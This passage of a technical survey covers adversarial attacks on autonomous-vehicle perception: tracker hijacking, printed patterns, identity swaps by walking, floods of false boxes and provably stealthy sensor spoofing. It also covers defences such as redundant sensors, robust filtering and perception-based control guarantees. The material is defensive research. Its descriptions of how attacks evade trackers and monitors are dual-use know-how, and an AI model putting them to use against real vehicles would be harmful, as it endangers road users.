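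Changing the settings did not remove the weakness. Jia and colleagues also tried deleting tracks after 5 frames and creating them after 2, and hijacking still took two to three frames. Deleting tracks sooner shortens the ghost's life, but hiding a real object for five frames is then enough to erase its track. The researchers also varied the assumed measurement variance, and hijacking still took two to three frames on average across the range that engineers normally use. Attacks on a single frame succeeded 50% of the time at a variance of 0.1 and 30% at 0.01. The worked example suggests the opposite order, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Pushing a track against its existing motion was easier than pushing it in the same direction.

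### From edited video to a printed pattern

*Physical hijacking attacks against object trackers* (2022) describes an early physical version of this attack, which used a projector. It reports a success rate of 92%, usually within 0.3 to 3 seconds. The attack targeted trackers that follow one chosen object, whereas driving software has to follow many at once.

In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) retested the 2019 method and found a success rate well below its headline figure. It succeeded 24.8% of the time against three detectors and 8.3% against YOLOX, a newer one. Often the true box vanished without a false one replacing it, or little changed. Their own method succeeded 98.1% of the time on recorded video, averaged over four detectors and four trackers, and needed an average of 2.8 frames. The two results are compatible because the tracker was always vulnerable, but controlling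 the detector was difficult.

Changing the assumed measurement variance again offered little protection, since the new attack worked about equally well at values of 0.1, 1 and 10. StrongSORT, a tracker that adjusts the variance to the detector's confidence in each box, still lost the object in 97.5% of attacks. This adjustment can only help if the detector's confidence is low when it is wrong, and an attacker would want to make it high.

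Ma and colleagues then fixed a printed pattern about 74 cm square to the back of a real car and filmed it inside and on the roof of a parking structure. The attack succeeded in 77.5% of 40 recordings, more often in bright light than in dim light. Without the pattern, the tracker behaved normally every time.

To see how a car would respond, they fed the positions of hijacked tracks into Apollo in a driving simulator. The simulated car stopped needlessly in 91% of the runs where a parked car seemed to pull out, and crashed in 71% of those where the car ahead seemed to move aside. Neither happened without the attack. The simulated cameras never saw the pattern, so the crash figure depends on how faithfully the inserted positions represent a real attack. The speeds were also only 20 and 40 km/h.

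Of five simple defences that clean up the image, only a strong blur noticeably reduced the attack's success, and it also made the detector less accurate. Ma and colleagues knew of no provable defence for the detector and tracker together, though engineers can verify some networks against small image changes. A monitor that checks the tracker's input has theoretical limits. Adding a second type of sensor, such as lidar, would make the attack harder, but Ma and colleagues cite work in which attacking the camera alone misled a combined system.

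More recent detectors estimate an object's box in three dimensions, and small shifts in that box can cause errors in the software that uses it. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the detected position of another vehicle drift towards the attacked car's path by an average of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 m over three frames. They tested this on recorded street scenes with two combinations of tracking, prediction and planning software. The software planned hard braking in 55% of cases with one combination and 62% with the other.

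The rate of hard braking seems to depend on how evenly the shift grows as well as on its size. When Ju and colleagues dropped the requirement that the shift grow evenly from frame to frame, the final shift fell from 0.68 to 0.51 m, and the rate of hard braking with one combination fell from 57.5 to 26.7%. Two other changes to the method left slightly smaller final shifts, of 0.48 and 0.43 m, but lowered the rate less, to 35.0 and 46.7%. Dropping the requirement that the shift be large reduced the shift to 0.12 m and lowered the rate the most, to 15.8%. These results are what one would expect if the software reacts to an apparent velocity.

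Both groups assumed the attacker has full access to the detector, including its internal parameters. Ju and colleagues tested how much this access matters by using a pattern designed for one detector against two others. The largest final shift was 0.13 m, so an attacker who does not know the model would probably achieve little with this method. Not knowing the tracker is less of an obstacle, because most trackers work alike, and Ma and colleagues needed no details of it.

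### Misleading the tracker by walking

*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the tracker rather than the detector. Every detected box can be accurate, because the attack exploits the filter's assumption that objects keep a constant velocity. Suppose a person walks quickly up to someone else from behind and stops abruptly. The filter predicts that the first person will keep walking, so their predicted box lands near the second person. The tracker may then get a better total overlap by swapping the two identities, which attaches each person's history to the other. A car that uses those histories to predict paths could then predict the wrong direction for a pedestrian.

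In simulation, with movements calculated frame by frame, the swap always worked against SORT, a simple and widely used tracker. The same movements worked 45 to 93% of the time against five others. When people walked simplified versions of these movements, the swap worked at most 45% of the time. That figure overstates the attack's effect, because ordinary crossings confused the same trackers up to 20% of the time. The swap never worked against StrongSORT in five of the six walking settings, but it worked in 77 to 85% of simulated cases. Those simulations gave both people the same appearance, which removed a cue that StrongSORT uses in addition to motion.

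This case is hard to cover with a safety guarantee. A bound on the detector error would not be enough, because the problem can occur even when that error is zero. The engineers would also need a limit on how sharply objects can change speed, but pedestrians can stop almost at once.

### Floods of false boxes

An attacker can also overwhelm the tracker rather than steer it. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested the trackers SORT, Deep SORT, Strong SORT and OC-SORT on seven maps in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They slightly changed every camera image for 300 consecutive frames, which made the detector report large numbers of nonexistent objects.

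One measure was HOTA, which combines how accurately a tracker finds objects with how consistently it keeps their identities. With YOLOv3 as the detector, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17%, and with the slightly newer YOLOv4 it fell to 25–27%. The choice of detector mattered far more than the choice among the four trackers, which changed the score under attack by only about two points.

Another score, MOTA, adds up the misses, false objects and identity changes, divides the total by the number of real objects, and subtracts the resulting percentage from 100%. It can fall below zero, and in the worst case it was −773%, which means almost nine errors for every real object.

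Wu and colleagues conclude that attacking the detector alone is enough to defeat the tracker. This seems to contradict the title of the 2019 study by Jia and colleagues, but the two attacks differ. Jia and colleagues compared hijacking with hiding one object, and the tracker bridges the gaps in detection that hiding causes. In the 2026 study by Wu and colleagues, the false boxes persisted long enough to satisfy the rule for creating tracks. The trackers were largely unaffected in the first frames, while false boxes were still rare.

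The practical threat from this attack is uncertain. Wu and colleagues used detectors from 2018 and 2020, worked entirely in simulation, and needed full access to the model and the ability to alter the camera's images directly. They tried applying one fixed change to all images, which would be easier, but it did less damage. Most of the false objects it produced were birds or chairs, which driving software that tracks only vehicles would ignore.

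Many false boxes can also slow the tracker down, because it has to run a separate filter for each track and include each one in the matching. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes an attack that raised the average number of tracks from about 20 to nearly 1,700. Tracking time rose from 3 to 140 milliseconds per frame on a computer of the kind used in vehicles and robots. At 30 frames a second, the tracker would fall more than three frames further behind with each frame it processed.

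Some newer trackers replace the Kalman filter with a single neural network that detects objects and carries a learned record of each from frame to frame. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, attacked five such trackers on pedestrian videos and lowered HOTA by up to about 30 points. These trackers smooth out isolated errors, as a filter does, but a corrupted record also affects later frames. They can also hold only a fixed number of records, so persistent false objects can push out real ones.

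## False sensor data that no monitor can recognise

The attacks on trackers each exploited particular software, and a better tracker or an added lidar might have exposed them. Control theorists study the more general question of whether an attacker can produce false data that no monitor, however well designed, could recognise. The answer depends on how much of the data the attacker controls.

### Control of every relevant sensor

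Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, study systems whose controller combines camera images with ordinary sensors such as gyroscopes. They treat a monitor as any rule that looks at all the data received so far and decides whether an attack is under way. Every such rule has a false alarm rate and a detection rate. A rule that ignores the data and raises the alarm at random 5% of the time has a rate of 5% for both. Khazraei and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no rule can do better than random guessing, and $\epsilon$-stealthy if every rule satisfies

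$$p_{\text{detection}}\le p_{\text{false alarm}}+\epsilon$$

at every moment after the attack begins. If $\epsilon=0.1$, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate has at most a 15% chance of recognising the attack.

This definition covers even monitors that nobody has invented yet. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of the sensor data in normal operation and $Q$ their distribution under attack. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the rule with the smallest sum of false alarm and miss rates raises the alarm when the data are likelier under $Q$ than under $P$. Even this rule does badly if the two distributions nearly coincide. Khazraei and colleagues measure how far apart they are by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and prove that an attack is $\epsilon$-stealthy if

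$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon^2}.$$

For $\epsilon=0.1$ the right-hand side is about 0.01. Many earlier papers defined stealth relative to one type of monitor, which is a weaker property. As *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) points out, an attack that evades a monitor based on a filter's predictions may still be visible to another type of monitor.

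The theorem assumes a very powerful attacker, who can replace the camera images before they reach the controller, along with the readings of any other sensor that would contradict the false images. The attacker knows how the system moves and can plan ahead, but doesn't need to know the neural network or the noise levels. A printed pattern on the back of a car gives far less control than this. Khazraei and colleagues think that physical tricks may not be enough to alter the images in this way, so the attacker would have to get into the camera's software or its connection to the controller.

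With that much control, the attacker can supply data consistent with normal operation while the real system drifts out of its safe set. Khazraei and colleagues derive conditions under which such an attack exists, and two properties of the system make these conditions easier to meet.

The first is fast divergence in open loop, meaning without corrections from the controller. For example, a rod balanced on its end falls over if nothing corrects it. The faster a system diverges, the sooner it becomes unsafe and the less data a monitor can collect before then.

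Fast convergence in closed loop is normally desirable, but it also helps hide the attack. The attack begins with a small discrepancy between the false data and what normal operation would have produced. Because the controller responds to the false data, it corrects this discrepancy as it would any other disturbance, and a good controller does so before much evidence builds up.

An accurate detector has a similar drawback. For a linear system with a linear controller, Khazraei and colleagues place a limit on the evidence available to a monitor, and this limit rises with the detector's error bound. A worse detector could therefore leave the attacker with no guarantee of staying hidden from the monitor. They do not recommend using one, because it would also make the car steer worse when there is no attack.

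They simulated a balanced rod and a car keeping its lane at 25 m/s. Without corrections, a small error in the car's heading takes it steadily further from the centre of the lane, though it diverges less violently than the rod. They ran two standard monitors on the car, each with a 5% false alarm rate. One tested the size of each innovation and the other added up small deviations over time. Over 1,000 runs, the average number of alarms was the same before and after the attack began, even though the car left its intended path.

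The theorem shows that suitable false images exist, but not that an attacker could produce convincing ones for a busy street. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that does not meet them may still be vulnerable. Khazraei and colleagues expect a system that is stable without its controller to be protected, but leave the formal analysis to later work.

This result limits what better monitoring software can achieve if the attacker controls all of its inputs. Detecting the attack requires independent information, as does detecting a constant bias that a filter absorbs. A sensor beyond the attacker's reach can provide that information if it would register the drift. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) builds its defence on a subset of secure sensors, and assumes an attacker who knows the dynamics, the controller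 and even the monitor's alarm threshold.

### Control of some of the sensors

If the attacker controls only some of the sensors, the false data conflict with the readings from the others. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, give the exact condition under which these conflicts are enough to recover the true state. They consider a linear system with known dynamics and $p$ sensors. The attacker picks at most $s$ of them, never changes that choice, and can make them report anything. The other sensors are exact. The defender knows the limit $s$ but not which sensors the attacker picked.

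A system is observable if its state can be worked out from enough successive measurements. Shoukry and Tabuada call a system $s$-sparse observable if it remains observable after any $s$ sensors are removed. They prove that the defender can always recover the state if and only if the system is $2s$-sparse observable.

The factor of two arises because two states could both explain the data, each with a set of up to $s$ sensors assumed false. The two sets contain at most $2s$ sensors in total, so at least $p-2s$ sensors are consistent with both states. If those remaining sensors determine the state by themselves, the two states must be the same. If they don't, the attacker can construct data that fit two different states equally well. No method can therefore guarantee recovery once the attacker controls half the sensors or more.

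The smallest useful case has three redundant detectors, one of them corrupted. Here $p=3$ and $s=1$, so each detector must be able to determine the state on its own. In the car example each of them can, because successive distances also give the closing speed. Suppose the car is 30 m from an obstacle, approaches it at 5 m/s and takes ten images a second. Two detectors report 30, 29.5 and 29 m, while the third reports 30 m every time. If the distance were constant, two detectors would be wrong, which the assumption of at most one corrupted detector rules out, so the car must be approaching. With only two detectors, either could be the wrong one, and there would be no way to tell which from the data.

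The number of sensors alone does not determine whether the condition holds. If a radar that measures only closing speed replaces one of the three detectors, the condition fails, because removing the other two leaves no information about distance.

The theorem gives exact recovery in the absence of noise, as *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes, but real detectors always err a little. With three distance readings, a simple way to handle these errors is to take the middle one. If the two uncorrupted detectors are each within 1 m of the truth, the middle reading is either one of theirs or lies between them, so it is also within 1 m, whatever the third detector reports. The rule still needs an error bound for two of the three detectors on every image.

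### Why redundant detectors fail together

A detector that is badly wrong counts towards $s$ even if no one attacked it, so a system of three detectors loses its guarantee whenever two of them are badly wrong about the same object.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how often this happens on 2,000 images from the CARLA driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. For each pair of detectors, they report the share of objects that at least one detector handled correctly and the share that both did. These shares give the sum of the two detectors' error rates, which determines the highest rate of joint errors to expect if the detectors erred independently.

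| Pair of detectors | Both wrong (%) | At most, if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n and SSD | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1 | 3.9 |

YOLOv8n alone was wrong on 19.4% of objects. A second detector, the closely related YOLOv11n, was also wrong on three quarters of those objects. FCOS and SSD were the best of the 21 pairs, but they still failed together nearly twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

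Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors with similar architectures share more errors. Their figures mostly support this, although YOLOv5n and SSD, the pair that shares the most errors, come from different families. Nagao and Machida weighted every object equally, so their results do not show how often two detectors both missed an object close enough to hit.

Adding more detectors helped little. All five detectors in the main comparison were wrong together on about 4.4% of objects. If each had been wrong on a fifth of objects, independently of the others, all five would have been wrong together on only about 0.03%. No voting rule can correct an error that all the detectors share. Voting also made poor use of the differences between detectors. On a standard accuracy score, RetinaNet alone reached 0.588, a majority vote of four detectors reached 0.609, and a majority vote of five reached only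 0.559.

The images are part of the reason. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa et al., 2021) compared 52 image classifiers on distorted pictures, correcting for the agreement expected by chance between any two accurate models. Most of the models made the same mistakes, even when their training methods differed substantially. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) attributes much of this agreement to the dataset, since most images were either easy or too hard for every network. Architecture also matters. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found strongly correlated errors between two similar neural networks on small photographs. Detectors trained on the same pictures are therefore likely to have difficulty in the same situations, which may be those where a car most needs an independent check.

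An attacker can also target several detectors at once. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) tested 28 detectors and found that printed patterns designed against one architecture also considerably reduced the accuracy of others. Ju and colleagues' pattern, by contrast, barely shifted the positions reported by detectors it was not designed for. It seems easier to make another model's output inaccurate than to control what it reports. If all the detectors use the same camera, an attacker who controls its images controls all of them, so they count as one sensor in the theorem.

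### Acting safely without knowing which sensor is right

If two of three detectors may be wrong, the defender can no longer identify the true state but can still list the possibilities. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) shows that when up to $s$ of $p$ sensors are corrupted, $s$-sparse observability leaves only a finite number of plausible states. This is half the redundancy that full recovery requires. Each group of $p-s$ sensors that could be intact is consistent with at most one state. With three detectors and up to two corrupted, each detector is such a group, so there are at most three plausible states, one of which is true. With less redundancy, an attacker can make infinitely many states plausible.

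Tan and colleagues then use a safety filter that allows only actions safe in every plausible state. If the detectors report an obstacle at 20, 30 and 40 m, the car brakes as if it were at 20 m. This protects the car without an error bound on the corrupted sensors, but any one detector can stop the car by falsely reporting an obstacle. There may also be no action that is safe in every plausible state, for example if one state requires hard braking and another has a lorry close behind.

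Tan and colleagues need stronger conditions to guarantee safety in advance against every possible attack. More than half of the sensors must be uncorrupted, and the plausible states must agree on everything that affects the safety requirement, now or later. The attacker may then confuse the system about other quantities without endangering it.

All of this theory is for linear systems. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends it to general nonlinear systems, and *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) applies it to flight control.

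### Control of a random share of the measurements

Many systems have only one detector, so any redundancy must come from comparing its measurements over time. In *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) ask what a filter can achieve if an attacker corrupts a fixed fraction of the measurements.

In their model, the attacker controls each time step with probability $\eta$, which must be below one half. The attacker can replace the measurements at those steps with any values and coordinate them over the whole run, but cannot choose which steps to control. The other measurements have ordinary Gaussian errors. The defender knows the motion model but not which measurements are false.

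No method can recover the true trajectory to arbitrary accuracy in this setting, even with $\eta=0$. More data do not keep bringing the estimate closer to the truth, as they do in most statistical problems, because every new measurement comes with a new state to estimate and the process noise makes old measurements gradually less useful. In the car-following example, the filter's variance settled at 0.5 m² and would have stayed there for ever.

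Chen and colleagues therefore compare their estimator with an oracle, an imaginary competitor that knows which measurements are clean and makes the best possible use of them. For a single measured quantity, and leaving out a term for the starting state, they score an estimated trajectory $\hat x$ over $T$ steps by

$$L(\hat x)=\frac1T\sum_{k}\left(a_k\frac{(z_k-H\hat x_k)^2}{R}+\frac{\hat w_k^2}{Q}\right),$$

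where $a_k$ is 1 for clean measurements and 0 for corrupted ones, and $\hat w_k$ is the process noise that the trajectory implies. $R$ and $Q$ are again the variances of the measurement error and the process noise. A low score means that the trajectory fits the clean measurements without implausible jumps. The oracle achieves the lowest possible score. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their estimator exceeds it by at most

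$$C\,\eta\log\frac1\eta\left(1+\frac QR\log\log T\right)$$

plus a term that vanishes in long runs. The constant $C$ depends on the system. The bound shrinks to zero with the corrupted fraction, and the length of the run hardly matters: at ten images a second, $\log\log T$ is about 2.4 for an hour and 2.6 for a day. An ordinary Kalman filter has no such bound, since one sufficiently extreme measurement can cause an error of any size.

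The estimator searches jointly for a trajectory and a set of clean measurements. The trajectory must follow the motion model, about a fraction $1-\eta$ of the measurements must be clean, and the clean measurements in each stretch of time must carry enough information about the state. The last requirement is reasonable because the corruptions occur at random, so they seldom affect all the informative measurements in a long stretch. Chen and colleagues show that a relaxed version of this search runs in polynomial time.

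This version uses the whole recording, including later measurements, which a moving car does not yet have. To make predictions during a run, Chen and colleagues apply the method to the data so far, discard measurements that lie too far from the result, and pass the rest to a standard Kalman filter. The average squared error of its predictions exceeds the oracle's by an amount that also shrinks with $\eta$ but grows with $\log T$.

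Simpler methods fail when the state can wander. If the distance follows a random walk, its typical size after $T$ steps is proportional to $\sqrt T$. A rule that rejects all measurements above a fixed size needs a threshold at least that high to keep the genuine ones, so it also accepts false ones that are equally large. A fairly simple cut-off works in systems that always return to the same region. Engineers have long used other remedies, such as limiting the influence of a large innovation, and *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering* (2025) is a recent example. These can work well against stray outliers, but false data coordinated by an attacker is a different problem. *Robust Filtering* (2025), which treats outliers and biases, assumes that the corruption is not adversarial and leaves the adversarial case to future work.

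### What happens when the attacker chooses the moment

The guarantee depends on the corruptions falling at random. Chen and colleagues prove that it disappears if the attacker can choose the time steps, even with the same total number of corruptions. If an attacker can corrupt 100 of 1,000 frames and chooses them all from the last 200, half the measurements in that stretch can support a false trajectory that is statistically as plausible as the true one. No algorithm can then tell which half to believe. In the car-following example, with a process variance of 0.5 m² per frame, the two trajectories would typically be about 14 m apart by the end, so any estimate would be at least 7 m from one of them.

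A learned detector's errors tend to persist from frame to frame, so they resemble this second case more than the first. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of being corrupted, the chance that three given consecutive frames were all corrupted would be 1 in 1,000. Tracker hijacking needs about three corrupted frames in a row, and an attacker can cause them deliberately.

The theorem also excludes the constant-velocity motion model, which most trackers use. Chen and colleagues require that a disturbance never grow beyond a fixed multiple of its original size as the system evolves. A random walk meets this requirement, but in a constant-velocity model a small error in speed makes the position error keep growing. They also exclude systems that diverge exponentially, because above a certain rate of lost measurements even the oracle loses track of them.

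In *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems*, Kim and Lavaei (2026) study the related problem of learning the motion model itself from partly corrupted data. They prove guarantees for attack probabilities approaching one half, but assume the attacker can use only a predetermined set of channels.

Chen and colleagues' guarantee is also difficult to use for a car because it limits only the average error over a run, and a run with a low average can still include a few seconds of dangerous error. Their analysis of complete recordings gives a band around the estimate that contains the true trajectory at every step with high probability. This is closer to what a safety margin needs, but the band's width depends on constants that they do not calculate, so an engineer could not use it to calculate a distance in metres.

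## A camera-guided car kept close to its training data

Chen and colleagues allow false measurements of any size, but a detector that nobody is attacking usually errs more regularly. It is accurate on images like those in its training set and gets worse as images become less familiar. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) uses this regularity to derive a worst-case guarantee for a car that works out its position from a dashboard camera. The controller keeps the car close to where engineers collected the training images, because the detector is reliable there.

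Dean and colleagues show when a controller can keep the car near the places in its training data while the detector error stays small. These two conditions depend on each other, because the controller can only keep the car near those places if the error is small, and the error is only sure to be small if the car stays near them.

### Two bounds that depend on each other

The analysis assumes that the car follows a known linear motion model and that a given state of the car always produces the same image. The detector error is then a fixed function $e(x)$ of the state $x$. It may be biased and correlated from frame to frame.

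Let $x_d$ be a state at which the engineers took a training image. Dean and colleagues assume that within a radius $r$ of every such point, the error changes by at most $S$ metres for each metre the car moves away:

$$\|e(x)-e(x_d)\|\le S\,\|x-x_d\|.$$

Here $S$ is the slope, not the innovation variance it stood for earlier. The double bars stand for the largest component in absolute value. If the detector error is at most $e_0$ on the training images, it is at most $e_0+SD$ at a distance $D$ from the nearest training point.

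The other bound comes from the controller. Because everything is linear, the car's path is the sum of the path it would take with perfect measurements and its response to the detector errors. Two numbers describe these parts. The nominal deviation $\delta$ is the farthest the car would get from the training points with perfect measurements. The sensitivity $\varphi$ is the largest deviation that errors of size 1 or less could cause, whatever order they came in. If $D$ is now the largest deviation over the whole run and $E$ the largest detector error, then

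$$E\le e_0+SD,\qquad D\le\delta+\varphi E.$$

Substituting each inequality into the other gives

$$E\le\frac{S\delta+e_0}{1-S\varphi},\qquad D\le\frac{\delta+\varphi e_0}{1-S\varphi}.$$

This only works if $S\varphi$ is less than one. An error can push the car off course by up to $\varphi$ times the size of the error, and that displacement can increase the next errors by up to $S$ times the size of the displacement. Each trip around the closed loop therefore multiplies the error by at most $S\varphi$, and when $S\varphi$ is below one, the contributions add up to a finite total.

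The bound on $D$ must also be no larger than $r$, since the slope assumption holds only within that radius. Together, the two requirements amount to

$$\varphi\le\frac{1-\delta/r}{S+e_0/r}.$$

The argument is not circular, because the car's state at any step depends only on earlier detector errors. If the car has stayed within its bound so far, the errors have stayed within theirs, so the next state is within its bound too. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

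The paper prints the error bound as $(\delta+e_0)/(1-S\varphi)$, without the $S$ in front of $\delta$, but its argument leads to the version above. When $S$ is below one, the slip only makes the printed bound looser than necessary. $S$ must be below one for any vehicle that relies on the detector alone for its position. If such a detector is always wrong by a metre, the controller holds the car a metre off course, so $\varphi$ is at least 1, and the bound requires $S\varphi<1$. A useless detector that reported the same position for every image near a training point would have a slope of 1, because its error would grow by a metre with every metre the car moved.

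### The bounds in metres

Suppose $S=0.2$, the training error is 0.1 m, the sensitivity $\varphi$ is 2, the nominal deviation is 0.5 m and the radius is 2 m. Then $1-S\varphi=0.6$. The detector error is at most $(0.1+0.1)/0.6\approx0.33$ m, and the car stays within $(0.5+0.2)/0.6\approx1.17$ m of its training data. The printed formula would give an error bound of 1 m.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the controller is more sensitive and everything else stays the same:

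| Sensitivity | Bound on detector error (m) | Bound on deviation (m) | Does the guarantee hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.17 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.00 | Only just |
| 4 | 1.00 | 4.50 | No, the deviation could exceed the radius |
| 5 | None | None | No, $S\varphi=1$ |

Engineers can choose the sensitivity, within limits, when they design the controller. Dean and colleagues use a method called system level synthesis, which directly optimises the car's responses to disturbances and errors instead of the controller's gains. The limit on $\varphi$ then becomes a constraint that standard software can handle. However, a controller that reacts less to its measurements also follows its route less closely, which increases $\delta$. A route far from the training data increases $\delta$ as well. The car's dynamics may also make it impossible for any controller to meet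 the condition.

### Estimating the slope

The slope depends on both the network and how the camera turns positions into images, so nobody can know it in advance. Dean and colleagues estimate it from extra images taken at many known states within the radius $r$ of each training point. For each image, they divide the change in detector error by the distance from the training point, and they use the largest ratio as the estimate $\hat S$.

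The true slope could be larger, because the worst state may lie between the sampled ones. If every state in the neighbourhood is within $\varepsilon$ of a sample, then

$$S\le\hat S\left(1+\frac\varepsilon\tau\right)+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\tau}.$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the error can change between any two nearby states, and the steepest slope is known to occur farther than $\tau$ from the training point. For example, if $\hat S=0.15$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ m, $\tau=1$ m and $L=0.35$, the slope is at most 0.2, the value used above. But if $L$ is actually 3.5, the formula guarantees only that the slope is below about 0.52. With a sensitivity of 2, $S\varphi$ could then exceed one, and the car would have no guarantee.

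The whole guarantee therefore depends on $L$, which testing cannot establish. Test images can show that an assumed $L$ is too small, but a finite number of them cannot rule out a sudden jump in the error between two samples. Taking more samples reduces $\varepsilon$ and with it the effect of a wrong $L$, but the number needed rises steeply. Covering a radius of 2 m at a spacing of $\varepsilon=0.1$ m takes 20 samples per dimension, or 400 around each training point for a position on a plane. A four-dimensional state takes 160,000 per training point.

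The assumption that the state determines the image is also strong. The same stretch of road looks different in rain, at dusk, or with a lorry parked beside it. Dean and colleagues expect the result to extend to disturbances that have only a limited effect on the detector, such as random pixel noise or small obstructions, but a slope measured in sunshine still can't be used to estimate the slope in fog.

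### When the condition is necessary

Worst-case conditions are often much stricter than they need to be. Dean and colleagues prove that, for some systems, this one cannot be relaxed.

To see why, suppose the car is a distance $d$ to one side of a training point, and the detector error there is $Sd$ in the direction that hides the displacement. If a constant error is the most harmful kind for this controller, this error makes the car settle at a displacement of $\varphi Sd$. When $S\varphi=1$, that displacement equals $d$, so the car never returns to the training point. When $S\varphi>1$, the displacement can grow.

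Their example is a simple vehicle under linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the standard combination of a Kalman filter with optimal feedback. They construct an error function with slope $1/\varphi$ for which the vehicle fails to settle at the training point, even though the detector has no error there. LQG is optimal when errors are Gaussian and independent of the state, but its design does not ensure that $\varphi$ stays below $1/S$.

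This result concerns the worst detector with a given slope. Another detector with the same slope might exaggerate displacements instead of hiding them, and the same controller could then be stable. An engineer who knows only the slope can't tell which kind of detector the car has.

### The simulated drives

Dean and colleagues tested their controller in two simulated settings. The first used 64 × 64 pixel images of a blurry white circle on a black background, with a linear function of the pixels as the detector. The second used 800 × 600 pixel dashboard images from CARLA and two detectors. One was a small neural network trained on about 30,000 images taken densely around a fixed route, and the other matched each new image to a database of about 200 images from known positions. For all three detectors, the error grew with distance from the training data roughly as the slope bound assumes.

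Over 200 runs, the controllers designed with the condition on $\varphi$ kept the car near its training data. The LQG controllers let it stray, after which the detector failed and the car lost its route. Controllers designed for worst-case errors of a fixed maximum size failed in the same way. The design therefore had to account for errors that grow as the car strays, as well as for bad errors in general.

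These results are good evidence that the feedback between position and error matters, but weaker evidence for the guarantee. Dean and colleagues report medians and quartiles, while the guarantee is about the worst moment of any run. The vehicle could also accelerate independently in two directions, like a hovercraft, and it followed a fixed route. The image-matching detector probably violated the slope assumption wherever matching failed. The vehicle stayed safe anyway, which suggests that the controller kept it away from those places.

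### Why a small average error is not enough

*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) shows with a small example that a closed loop can be unsafe even when its detector has an average error of zero. Developers usually judge a detector by its average error on test images.

In the example, the system is unstable without corrections, and its detector is perfect throughout a known region except at one point, where it reports zero. A single point doesn't affect the detector's average error, but a route can lead the system exactly there. The controller then doesn't correct for the system's displacement, and the next command, which would otherwise have been harmless, sends the system to the edge of the region. The detector reports zero there and everywhere beyond, so the system keeps moving away.

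A closed loop therefore needs a pointwise guarantee, meaning an error bound that holds at every state the system might visit. Dean and Recht prove one for a simple detector that outputs a weighted average of the positions of similar training images. To collect the images, engineers drive the system to positions spread evenly over the region while a second, noisier sensor measures its position. Dean and Recht assume that each position produces a different image and that images change continuously with position. Then, with high probability, a bound of known form holds for the detector's error at every point in the region.

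The drawback is the amount of data. Let $p$ be the number of dimensions of the state that affect the image, and $T$ the number of training images. Dean and Recht compare the controller's worst-case performance with what it would achieve with a perfect detector. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to

$$T^{-1/(p+4)}.$$

Halving this bound takes $2^{p+4}$ times as many images, which is 64 times as many for a position on a plane, 128 if the heading also matters, and 1,024 for a drone's full position and orientation. The number of images needed before the guarantee applies also grows exponentially with $p$, and faster for more sensitive controllers. These figures come from an upper bound for one simple type of detector, so a better detector might need less data, but any method that relies on nearby samples needs them throughout the space.

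Two of their CARLA simulations show the effect of gaps in the training data. A drone flew at 40 m with its camera pointing straight down, using a detector trained on 2,000 images taken on circles with radii of 35 to 45 m. It followed an oval whose shorter half-width was 38 m. When that half-width was 32 m, the route left the sampled ring, and the errors grew until the drone lost control. It did not regain control, even though the detector briefly recovered.

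A simulated car failed on a route that lay entirely inside the ring of positions sampled for training. Its images also depended on its heading, and the training data covered too few headings. A mapping program that added new images to its map during the drive succeeded on the same route. Closeness to the training data therefore has to be measured in every quantity that changes the image.

Dean and colleagues point out two obstacles to replacing dense sampling with statistics from test drives. First, a new controller takes the car to different places than the controller that collected the data, so the data no longer represent the images the detector will receive. Second, rare events take many samples to measure, and the paper cites work according to which guaranteeing 99.999% reliability with one standard measure of risk would take billions of samples.

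### Accuracy against robustness

A controller that relies less on its measurements is safer when they are bad, but it loses some precision when they are good. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove that this trade-off holds for linear filters with a fixed gain. They measure accuracy by the filter's mean squared error when the measurement variance is as expected, and robustness by how slowly that error rises as the true variance increases. For each level of accuracy there is a most robust filter, and the more accurate of these filters are less robust. The Kalman filter is the most accurate of them and the least robust.

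In the car-following example from earlier, the Kalman gain settled at 0.5. A more cautious filter could use a gain of 0.25. A short calculation gives the mean squared errors:

| True measurement variance (m²) | Kalman filter, gain 0.5 (m²) | Cautious filter, gain 0.25 (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as expected) | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.50 | 2.07 |

The cautious filter is worse in the conditions the engineers planned for and better once the variance exceeds 2.5 times its expected value.

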